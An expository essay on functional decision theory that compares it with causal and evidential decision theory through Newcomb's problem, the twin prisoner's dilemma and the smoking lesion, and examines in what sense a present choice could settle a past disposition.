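# Functional decision theory and whether a present choice can settle a past disposition

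## Predictors, dispositions and the two standard decision theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility, given what she wants and believes. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision function everywhere that this output matters. Her decision function is the mathematical mapping, computed by her deliberation, from beliefs, goals and observations to an act. One place where its output may matter is inside a prediction that somebody made about her long ago. Some people therefore describe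 the theory as a way of reaching into the past, and others consider that reason enough to reject it.

The puzzle behind the dispute is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has since left. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

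The predictor makes her forecast before the agent chooses, so she cannot base it on the choice itself. She must base it on something about the agent that she can examine at the time and that persists until the agent acts. This is a disposition, a standing state of the agent that exists before the choice and fixes or makes likely what the agent will choose. It might be greed, a considered opinion about Newcomb's problem, or a habit of reasoning that would produce such an opinion once the boxes appeared. The predictor could use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation to work out the disposition, and the problem would be the same in each case. Without a disposition to examine, she could not predict the choice reliably. If the agent decided by tossing a truly random coin, even the best predictor would be right only about half the time.

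Yudkowsky and Soares diagram this for one of their imaginary agents. A "predisposition" at the top has one arrow to the act and another that passes through the prediction to the contents of box B. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men worked, uses the same layout for a related puzzle in which Death forecasts which city a traveller will be in. The act and the forecast agree because they have a common cause, and neither causes the other.

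### Two theories and two answers

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on having done it. To condition on an act is to revise all of one's other beliefs as if one had just learned that one did it, including beliefs about things the act could not have caused.

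An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. Given that she takes only box B, the chance that it is full is 99%, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that she takes both boxes, the chance that box B is full is 1%, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. If the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of agent, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

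A causal decision theorist assigns some probability *p* to box B being full. Her act has no effect on *p*, so she uses the same *p* for both options. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 plus (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so she takes both boxes.

The same conclusion follows without any probabilities at all, and this is the form in which most people first feel its force. The payoffs are these:

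| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) sets out the argument for taking both boxes, although he rejects its conclusion. Box B is already full or already empty, and the agent's choice cannot causally affect which. In either case, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. According to the dominance principle, if an agent prefers one act to another given that some condition holds, and also given that it fails, and her choice cannot causally affect the condition, then she should prefer that act outright. So she should take both boxes. Yudkowsky has the reader picture a box B with no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see the contents but cannot signal. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, two-boxing yields $1,000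 more than one-boxing would with the same contents.

This argument depends on the proviso about causal influence. If the predictor watched the agent choose and only then filled box B, the table of payoffs would be the same, yet, as Yudkowsky remarks of a variant with such a predictor, every decision theorist would take one box. The claim that the agent's choice makes no difference to which column she is in justifies reading down the columns of the table. Causal decision theorists take "makes no difference" to mean "has no causal effect". A one-boxer who wants to resist the argument has to say that causal independence is the wrong kind of independence and explain what the right kind is.

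Both sides agree that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Causal decision theorists explain this by saying that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, much as an eccentric billionaire might pay people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky reports this comparison but does not accept it. The reply is reasonable taken alone, since paying people to hold a silly belief would not make the belief any less silly, but it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

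### A twin and a lesion

The psychological twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but involves no prediction, so the puzzle does not depend on a prediction coming before the choice. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must either cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

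The agent's payoffs are the same as in the table above, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "box B is full" and "the twin defects" in place of "box B is empty". The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that prisoner's dilemmas of this sort are Newcomb problems. The causal decision theorist defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. The evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin cooperates too.

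The twins could choose at the same moment, or the other twin could choose an hour later, so the appeal of cooperating cannot come from a wish to alter the past. If a theory implies that the agent should both cooperate here and one-box in Newcomb's problem, the reason is presumably the same in both cases. Newcomb's problem involves the past because the predictor makes its prediction before the agent chooses.

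The smoking lesion, a problem the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980, counts against EDT, although the previous two cases favor EDT for anyone who wants to end up with more money. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion causes people to love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. The rate among people without the lesion is 1%. An agent who can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to her, and escaping death by cancer is worth $1,000,000.

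The causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking gets her the $1,000 and has no effect on the lesion or the cancer. The evidential decision theorist refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. If smoking and the lesion are perfectly correlated, her expected payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. Refraining looks like a mistake to most people, because she gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news, and avoiding the news doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

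The smoking lesion example requires the agent to be unsure about her own desires, which is peculiar, because the lesion acts by making people love smoking. If she noticed her craving, she would already have the evidence, and smoking would add nothing to it. Some evidential decision theorists use this "tickle defence" to justify smoking, although the same reasoning leads them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them could not exist. They call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it, but include it for its historical importance.

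Yudkowsky had earlier replaced the cigarettes with chewing gum, partly because readers find it hard to set aside the fact that smoking really does cause cancer. In his version, a gene makes people both prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, the rates are 8% and 11%. Chewing is better for both groups, but it is also evidence that a person carries the gene and is therefore more likely to die.

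The lesion or gene plays the same role as the disposition in Newcomb's problem. Both exist before the choice, influence it, and separately determine whether the agent gets the large prize. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper did much to establish CDT, concluded that the two problems have the same structure and that a rational agent must treat them alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and refraining. Nozick was a two-boxer himself but was less sure of this. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length, he asks one-boxers to explain how the cases differ, and adds that even if they cannot, it does not follow that two-boxing is right.

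One difference is that Newcomb's problem has a predictor who models the agent's reasoning, and the gum case does not. Yudkowsky argues that a causal decision theorist would have to recognise this difference because it affects what such an agent would do beforehand. If the agent can make an irrevocable resolution before the predictor examines him, he will resolve to take one box, since the resolution will cause the predictor to fill box B. In the gum case he has no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because no resolution will remove a gene. So CDT itself treats the two cases differently, as long as the agent can commit himself early enough. This is a good argument that the structures differ, but it does not yet show that one-boxing is rational for somebody who arrives after the predictor has left.

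### Where functional decision theory came from

FDT is one of a series of attempts to find a single rule that gives both attractive answers, taking one box and smoking. In 2009 Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the group blog Less Wrong. It was the starting point of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best by the probabilities she held before she observed anything. A year later the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, published Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, in which an agent treats her decision as the output of an abstract computation that may also be running elsewhere. The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares reworked these ideas under the present name and credited several academic forerunners, including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed the paper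 for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but that the editors, who had already been through one round of revision, rejected it. He thought it made a significant point but criticized its clarity, its handling of the existing literature and its arguments. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper on the theory by Ben Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which starts from problems they consider fatal to both CDT and EDT. Levinstein does not hold the theory himself, according to a correction in a hostile Substack essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

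### The claim about the past

An agent who follows FDT takes one box without having resolved to do so in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such agents "can simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". Read strictly, this is odd, because a predisposition has to exist before the moment of choice. The sentence comes close to the claim at issue, that an agent's present choice settles what kind of agent the predictor saw.

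One objection is that the agent's choice today cannot change what the predictor saw last week. If the agent had a two-boxing disposition then but takes only one box today, she still finds it empty. On this view, the million rewards the earlier disposition rather than the act. Schwarz describes Newcomb's demon (his predictor) as favouring agents with a one-boxing disposition, and by the time the boxes are on the table an agent either has that disposition or lacks it. He makes the same complaint about blackmail, where a proponent of FDT would have the victim refuse to pay because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz replies that his victim has already received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table. It's not something you can choose."

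The 2017 paper contains a diagram of the beliefs of an agent who follows EDT, with an arrow running from her act to her predisposition. According to the caption, the arrow represents a correlation in those beliefs, not causation. The agent learns about her predisposition from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares replace the predisposition with a decision function in the diagram for their own agent, Fiona. Unlike a predisposition, a mathematical function has no date.

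The paper also does not contain the phrase "go back in time". Its authors deny any appeal to "retrocausal physics" and say Fiona knows that information cannot travel backwards. They come closest to the phrase when they raise the objection that Fiona behaves as if she controlled mathematical functions, and even things in her own past. They reply that she is no more deluded than a causal decision theorist who deliberates in a deterministic world. Yudkowsky was similarly careful in 2010. His agent surveys imagined worlds, picks the best, and finds out only afterwards that this world "alone was always real", so on this description she has not changed anything.

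Other defenders of one-boxing reject the time-travel reading outright, as in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*. In *Notes on can you control the past*, written as comments for the essayist Joe Carlsmith, Soares is willing to use the word "control", but says of the predictor, Omega, "It wasn't me who controlled the past, it was The Algorithm Omega looked at". By the algorithm he means the small part of a person that handles simple decision problems, and he thinks this part can have instances earlier than the person now choosing. Carlsmith is more comfortable saying that he himself has some control over a good enough predictor, and suspects that he and Soares are left with "debates about the best way to talk".

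The blunter wording, that a choice changes the past, appears mostly where a writer is uneasy with the theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes a case in which the agent already knows that a predictor has planted a bomb in one of two boxes, and explains why FDT favours that box "even though that would mean changing the past". It proposes treating the whole approach as a theory of commitment instead. In the comments under *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a reader who accepts this family of theories concedes that "you retroactively change the past" is a "genuinely bad" framing, and says that the correct way of thinking about it is a lot deeper.

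## How functional decision theory evaluates a choice

An agent who follows any of the three theories goes through the same steps. She starts with a model of the world, which might be a full probability distribution or a loose collection of beliefs. For each option, she alters a copy of the model to show how things would be if she took it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this copy her hypothetical for that option. She calculates the expected utility of each hypothetical and takes the option with the highest. The theories differ only in what the model must contain and how she should alter it.

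An agent uses hypotheticals to evaluate her options and does not hold them as beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper, which she throws away afterwards. Even if she is sure that she will turn an option down, she needs a hypothetical for it so that she can compare it with the option she prefers. James Joyce, who wrote one of the standard defences of CDT, held that expected-utility theories agree about value and disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". FDT proposes a third such perspective, alongside those of CDT and evidential decision theory.

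A woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An observer who conditions on her picking up the $1 bill should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if she asks the counterfactual question of what would happen if she took the $1 bill, she should conclude that she would end up with $99 less than if she took the $100 bill. Followers of CDT and FDT agree that she should ask the counterfactual question, but disagree about what she should hold fixed when she does.

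### The three equations

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule for EDT like this:

> EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is the probability distribution representing the agent's beliefs, x is what she has observed, and a is an act. OBS and ACT are the variables for her observations and her act, and V is the utility of the outcome. E(V | …) is the average value of V, weighted by her probabilities after conditioning on whatever follows the bar, and argmaxₐ selects the act with the highest average. The agent leaves out any act to which P assigns probability 0, because she cannot condition on something she is certain will not happen.

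The rule for CDT needs one more ingredient:

> CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

G is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The expression do(ACT = a) stands for an intervention, an operation defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets ACT to a directly, follows the arrows forward from it, and recomputes only the variables she reaches. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and substituting the chosen value for the variable in the other equations. The variable's causes keep their values.

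The rule for FDT has the same form as the rule for CDT, with the intervention in a different place:

> FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The underlined expression names a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever the FDT procedure outputs when it runs on her beliefs, her graph G and her observations. The expression on the left of the equation, which is not underlined, is the act that the procedure actually outputs. G now has to include arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as for causation. The agent takes these arrows as given, since nobody has a general method for finding them.

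An agent who follows CDT intervenes on her act, while an agent who follows FDT intervenes on the output of the function that produces the act. The CDT agent also conditions on the observation x, whereas the FDT agent uses x to select which variable to set. This second difference matters when the agent can see something the predictor has already done. It doesn't matter in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she sees nothing relevant before choosing.

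An agent following the rule uses a model that contains a variable for the result of the calculation she is doing with that model. This apparent circularity is harmless because she can include the variable without knowing its value, much as someone can wonder what she will decide before she has decided. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

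*Cheating Death in Damascus* sums up the rule as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action", and explains in a footnote that the agent is still choosing an act, not which algorithm to have. Her algorithm stays the same throughout, and she asks what would follow if it reached one conclusion or another.

### Newcomb's problem in two graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares give each theory an imaginary follower. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT.

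In Carl's graph, his disposition causes both his act and the prediction, and the prediction determines the contents of box B. His act and the contents of the box determine how much money he gets. When Carl evaluates one-boxing, he sets the act to "one box" and follows the arrows forward, which lead only to the money. Setting the act this way cuts its link to the disposition, so the disposition, the prediction and the contents of the box stay the same.

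In Fiona's graph, both the act and the prediction lie below the output of her decision function. When she evaluates one-boxing, she sets that output to "one box" and recomputes everything below it. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the prediction becomes "one box" unless the predictor has made a rare mistake, so the chance that box B is full is 99%. When she evaluates two-boxing, the same steps give a 1% chance that it is full.

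The three agents end up with these figures, where *p* is whatever probability Carl gives to the box being full:

| | Chance box B is full, taking one box | Chance box B is full, taking both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Carl (CDT) | *p* | *p* | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Fiona (FDT) | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

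Fiona therefore takes one box. Her figures are the same as Eve's, but she gets them by intervening, while Eve gets them by conditioning. Yudkowsky and Soares at one point mistakenly give Eve's expected value for taking one box as $999,000. Their own probability of 0.99 gives $990,000, and the error does not affect Eve's choice.

The 50.05% threshold for accuracy follows from the same payoffs. Let *R* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is worth *R* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − *R*) × $1,001,000 plus *R* × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *R* × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more when *R* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

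The derivation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) lists this assumption among the problem's conditions and notes that it can be relaxed. If the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability *r*₁ and about two-boxers with probability *r*₂, then by the same algebra one-boxing is worth more when *r*₁ + *r*₂ is above 1.001. A predictor can have a good overall record and still not meet this condition. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes and she forecasts two-boxing for everybody. She is right 99% of the time, but she never fills box B, so a one-boxer gets nothing.

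Unlike Eve, Fiona can use the figure *R* in her calculation only if the predictor's accuracy comes from some model of Fiona's reasoning. Neal, who defends CDT, thinks a predictor with present-day means could pass the threshold by using statistical patterns in facts such as a participant's age or grades. If the prediction depended only on such facts, changing the output of Fiona's function would presumably not change the prediction, and she would take both boxes.

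### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between a decision function and a good prediction of its output. This relation differs from both ordinary causation and mere correlation. In their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

An example from the literature is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Even if their designs differ, both display 7336 when they work properly, so someone who reads one display can be fairly sure of the other. She cannot be certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit or she might have misread a digit. A fallible predictor is like an unreliable calculator in that its errors weaken the dependence but don't remove it.

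Two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two on Earth share a lot of history that might explain their agreement, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one on the far side of the universe, where aliens discovered arithmetic independently. The two displays still agree, although no shared event explains why. The example separates logical agreement from causal history, but it is quite different from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has examined the agent and a common cause is certainly present.

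Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental match does not count as subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

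Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the difference between CDT and FDT using Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon" contains four letters if one counts tokens and two if one counts types. Carl intervenes on a token, his act of taking one box on this occasion. Fiona intervenes on a type, the output of her function wherever it is computed. Her act and the conclusion the predictor reached while modelling her are both tokens of that type, so her intervention changes both, whereas Carl's changes only his act.

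### Why Fiona does not take both boxes after all

Fiona understands her own theory, so she can predict that she will take one box and infer that the predictor foresaw this. That makes her about 99% sure that box B is full. At this point it seems she should take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000.

Fiona's confidence that the box is full is a belief about the actual world, and she does not carry it unchanged into her hypothetical for two-boxing. If Carl were 99% sure that the box was full, he would use that probability in both of his hypotheticals and compare $990,000 with $991,000. Fiona asks what would be true if her function had output "two boxes". In that hypothetical, the predictor, who is good at working out what the function outputs, has probably left the box empty, so she still compares $990,000 with $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares liken her to a mathematician who is certain that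 Fermat's last theorem is true but grants that if it were false, elliptic curves would have different properties.

Fiona has the same reply to the dominance argument, which holds the contents of the box fixed while varying the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They construct a rival dominance principle that holds the link between act and prediction fixed, and it favors one-boxing. They also concede that each way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't settle which way is right. This seems correct, and it weakens their case as well as Carl's. The calculator comparison also fits a perfect predictor better than one who errs 1% of the time. When the predictor is fallible, some people do take both boxes and find a million dollars, so Carl is imagining something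 that happens, though he and Fiona disagree over whether it is the right thing to imagine when deciding.

Fiona, unlike Eve, can also evaluate an option that she is certain she will reject. Eve evaluates an option by conditioning on it, which she cannot do if she gives it probability 0. If she were certain that she would take one box, she could not evaluate taking both. If she were certain that she would take both, she could not evaluate taking one, so she would take both. Fiona evaluates an option by intervening, which does not require the option to have any probability beforehand.

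Eve can choose badly when she is nearly certain of what she will do, even if no one is predicting her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray has hit her, and she would expect to lose $900. So she takes the $1, which keeps her belief about herself true. Carl and Fiona take the $100 because their decision doesn't affect whether a ray hits them.

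### The smoking lesion

Eve and Carl can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem for the smoking lesion by changing the labels. "Disposition" becomes "lesion", "prediction" becomes "cancer", and "taking both boxes" becomes "smoking". Eve refrains and Carl smokes. Fiona needs a new graph because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't work out what her function will output. In this graph, the function has an arrow to her act but none to the cancer. The chance of cancer is therefore the same in both of her hypotheticals, and she values smoking more than refraining, so she smokes.

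The full calculation is more awkward, because the lesion works by giving people a love of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this with two sets of preferences, one that values smoking at $1,000 and one that values it at −$1. The preferences are among the inputs to the decision function, so a Fiona with the lesion and a Fiona without it are running the procedure on different inputs. The agent cannot tell which Fiona she is. Suppose that she in fact loves smoking. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion, and *q* her probability that she would smoke if she had the other preferences. Her two hypotheticals are worth:

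> Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
>
> Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping cancer, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance. The second half of each line is identical because, if she lacks the lesion, the other function determines her action and her intervention changes nothing. Smoking therefore has a higher expected value, by *p* × $1,000.

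A critic might object that the lesion influences what the agent decides, so there should be an arrow from it to her decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* answers with a case of Joyce's, in which an agent is aiming a gun at a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and all of them hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10, and not shooting 0.

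Mathematics determines FDT's output for given beliefs, graph and preferences, so a lesion cannot change that output. But it can change which algorithm the agent's brain runs, so Soares and Levinstein add a node for the algorithm the agent actually uses and draw arrows to it from both the lesion and FDT's output. In the version they work through, some agents shoot automatically, some hold fire automatically, and the rest do as FDT recommends. The recommendation affects only the third group, where a fifth of the agents have the lesion and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average. FDT therefore recommends shooting.

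The argument about mathematics is sound, but it shows only that the lesion must act by some other route, which the original story does not specify. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that filling in the story in other ways would produce different problems with different answers. A follower of FDT therefore has to know more than a follower of CDT about how a lesion influences behaviour before she can begin her calculation.

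### When the theories agree

In most everyday decisions the three equations give the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition. Leaving aside the decision function itself, every correlation between the agent's act and anything else must exist because the act causes it. Then:

> E(V | ACT = a) = E(V | do(ACT = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a))

Someone deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket is in this position. Buying it costs her the price of the ticket and gives her a chance of winning the prize, but her choice is not correlated with which numbers come up. Eve, Carl and Fiona would all make the same choice.

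The theories can give different answers when something else correlates with the act. Fiona takes the correlation into account if it runs through the decision function, as it does with a predictor or a twin, but not if it comes from a background condition unrelated to that function, as in the smoking lesion. Eve takes it into account in both cases, and Carl ignores it in both.

### A separate node for the decision rule

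The graphs of Yudkowsky and Soares place a mathematical function above the act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a more general kind of graph, in which every ordinary variable has a second node, its mechanism, that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this rule to the decision and to the mechanism of the prediction, since the predictor bases her forecast on the rule. The decision rule replaces the vague "disposition" of the older graphs.

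With D for the decision, D̃ for the decision rule, U for utility and Obs for what the agent has observed, the quantities that the three agents maximise become:

> EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
>
> CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
>
> FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Eve treats her decision as evidence about her rule, and therefore about the prediction. Carl intervenes on the decision, which cuts it off from the rule. Fiona intervenes on the rule, which determines both the decision and the prediction. The last line simplifies the original theory slightly by having the agent choose a whole rule, rather than an output for her present observation as in the 2017 equation. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to work with whole policies anyway, and expect the difference to matter only in some multi-agent problems.

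MacDermott and colleagues also suggest how someone could estimate Eve's and Carl's quantities by observation and experiment, but they have no such method for Fiona's, which depends on logical as well as causal arrows. Estimating Eve's only requires recording what similar people choose when they face the problem and what they get. Estimating Carl's requires a randomised trial that assigns people an act in a way the predictor could not foresee. Both groups would find equally many full boxes, so those told to take both would come away $1,000 richer on average. If the experimenter instead assigned decision rules at random before the predictor examined anyone, people with a one-boxing rule would find a full box 99% of the time and would do far better than those with a two-boxing rule.

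The trial with decision rules involves nothing but ordinary causation, so a theory could recommend one-boxing without any appeal to logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues call it updateless CDT. An agent who follows it picks the rule with the best causal effects and does not condition on her observations. They conclude that FDT combines two separate ideas, this way of choosing a rule and a logical notion of causation in place of the physical one. The twin prisoner's dilemma separates them:

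| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players are programs with identical source code, and each player's computer compiles that code into a rule for playing. An agent could imagine changing only what her own computer produced. Her twin's rule would stay the same, so she would defect even though she is choosing a rule. She could instead imagine changing how the source code compiles on every computer. Her twin's rule would then change too, so she would cooperate. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, reasons in the second way.

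Updateless CDT and FDT also give different accounts of how a one-boxer reasons in Newcomb's problem, although both recommend one box. In updateless CDT, the agent's decision rule is a physical state of her brain, which the predictor examined last week. An agent who now imagines having a different rule is imagining that her brain was different last week and that this caused a different prediction. In Yudkowsky and Soares's hypothetical, last week's prediction differs too, but the variable that Fiona, the FDT agent, sets is the output of a function, not a past state of her brain.

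## Whether a present choice can settle a past disposition

Suppose the predictor examines Fiona on Monday, and on Friday Fiona takes one box and finds the million in it. Somebody who says that Friday's choice settled what kind of agent she was on Monday might mean any of these things:

1. Her choice caused her to have had a one-boxing disposition on Monday.
2. Her choice is evidence that she had one.
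3. If she had taken both boxes, she would have had a two-boxing disposition on Monday.
4. Her choice and her disposition both follow from one mathematical fact, that her decision function yields "one box" for this problem, and this fact has no date.

Defenders of FDT do not claim that a present choice causes a past disposition, and such a claim would not help them. Like most philosophers, Kment stipulates in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem involves no backwards causation. If it did, even a causal decision theorist would take one box.

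Taking both boxes is evidence that box B is empty, and everyone, including Carl and Eve, accepts this. But that evidence cannot be FDT's reason for one-boxing, because smoking is also evidence of the lesion, and Fiona, who follows FDT, still smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares assert the counterfactual claim. They imagine Carl walking away from a perfect predictor with $1,000 and write that if he had one-boxed, "Box B would have been full, and Carl would have been rich." They explain in parentheses that they are supposing CDT to be the sort of theory that predictably takes one box. This differs from supposing that Carl takes one box on this occasion, and Schwarz's main objection depends on the difference.

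Yudkowsky and Soares also assert the mathematical claim. Fiona does not imagine that 6288 + 1048 could have a different sum next week, and for the same reason she does not imagine that her function could give different outputs for the same input on Monday and on Friday. So she does not imagine a difference between what she does and what a competent predictor foresaw. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they refer to a mathematical object only to simplify the exposition, and that they take no position on what kind of thing a computation is.

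The mathematical fact explains why the choice and the forecast match, but it doesn't let Fiona compare her options, because a function has only one output for a given input. To compare them, she has to suppose a different output and work out what would follow. FDT therefore also needs the conditional that if her function had yielded "both boxes", the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing. This conditional supposes a different output of the function, whereas the counterfactual claim in the list supposes a different act, so someone could accept either and reject the other.

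The word "disposition" is ambiguous between what a person would choose now and what she would choose after further thought. Suppose Fiona favoured two-boxing on Monday, changed her mind after reading a good argument on Wednesday, and faced the boxes on Friday. On Monday she would have taken both boxes, but she was already someone who would come round to one-boxing by Friday if she met that argument. A predictor who only asked her opinion on Monday would have left the opaque box empty whatever she did on Friday, while one who worked out where her thinking would end up would have filled it. FDT's claim applies only to the second kind of predictor, so the fact that people sometimes act against the opinions they held last week is no objection to the theory.

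### What Lewis thought a determined agent could do

A post on Less Wrong, *decisions ontologically shifting to determinism*, lists three natural assumptions that cannot all be true: people freely choose among several options, the present state of the world is fixed independently of which one they choose, and each brain state at the moment of decision leads to only one choice. If a different choice requires a different brain state, a person who could have chosen otherwise could have had a different brain state when she chose. The post gives up the first assumption, at least in the form that requires several choices to be possible from the same state.

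David Lewis wanted to keep the ability to do otherwise. In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), he supposes that the past and the laws of nature together determined that he would not raise his hand, but maintains that he was still able to raise it. If he had, some law would not have held. His imagined opponent takes this to mean that he can break the laws of nature and asks, "Can you also bend spoons?" (quoted in Uzquiano's course notes, *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*).

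Lewis replies that he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have failed, but he was not able to make a law fail. The second ability is stronger. Someone who throws a stone through a window has this stronger ability over the window, because the throw causes it to break. If Lewis had raised his hand, the small departure from law would have come just before his hand went up, and raising his hand would not have caused it.

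Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, quotes a general distinction between a weak and a strong sense in which a person could have rendered a proposition false. It applies to any proposition, including one about the past. A person could have rendered a proposition false in the weak sense if she was able to do something such that, had she done it, the proposition would have been false, whether or not her act would have made it false. The strong sense also requires that her act, or something it caused, would have made the proposition false.

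Fiona had a one-boxing disposition on Monday, and no one in this dispute thinks she could have rendered that proposition false in the strong sense. A defender of the counterfactual claim can say that she could have rendered it false in the weak sense, because she was able to take both boxes, and if she had, she would have had a different disposition on Monday. This involves neither time travel nor contradiction.

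Pruss points out that Lewis has to reject the principle that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. A defender of one-boxing who borrows Lewis's distinction has to reject it too. She may say that Fiona's disposition would have been different if Fiona had chosen differently, but she may not infer that Fiona can bring about that difference, so her claim is weaker than the word "settle" suggests.

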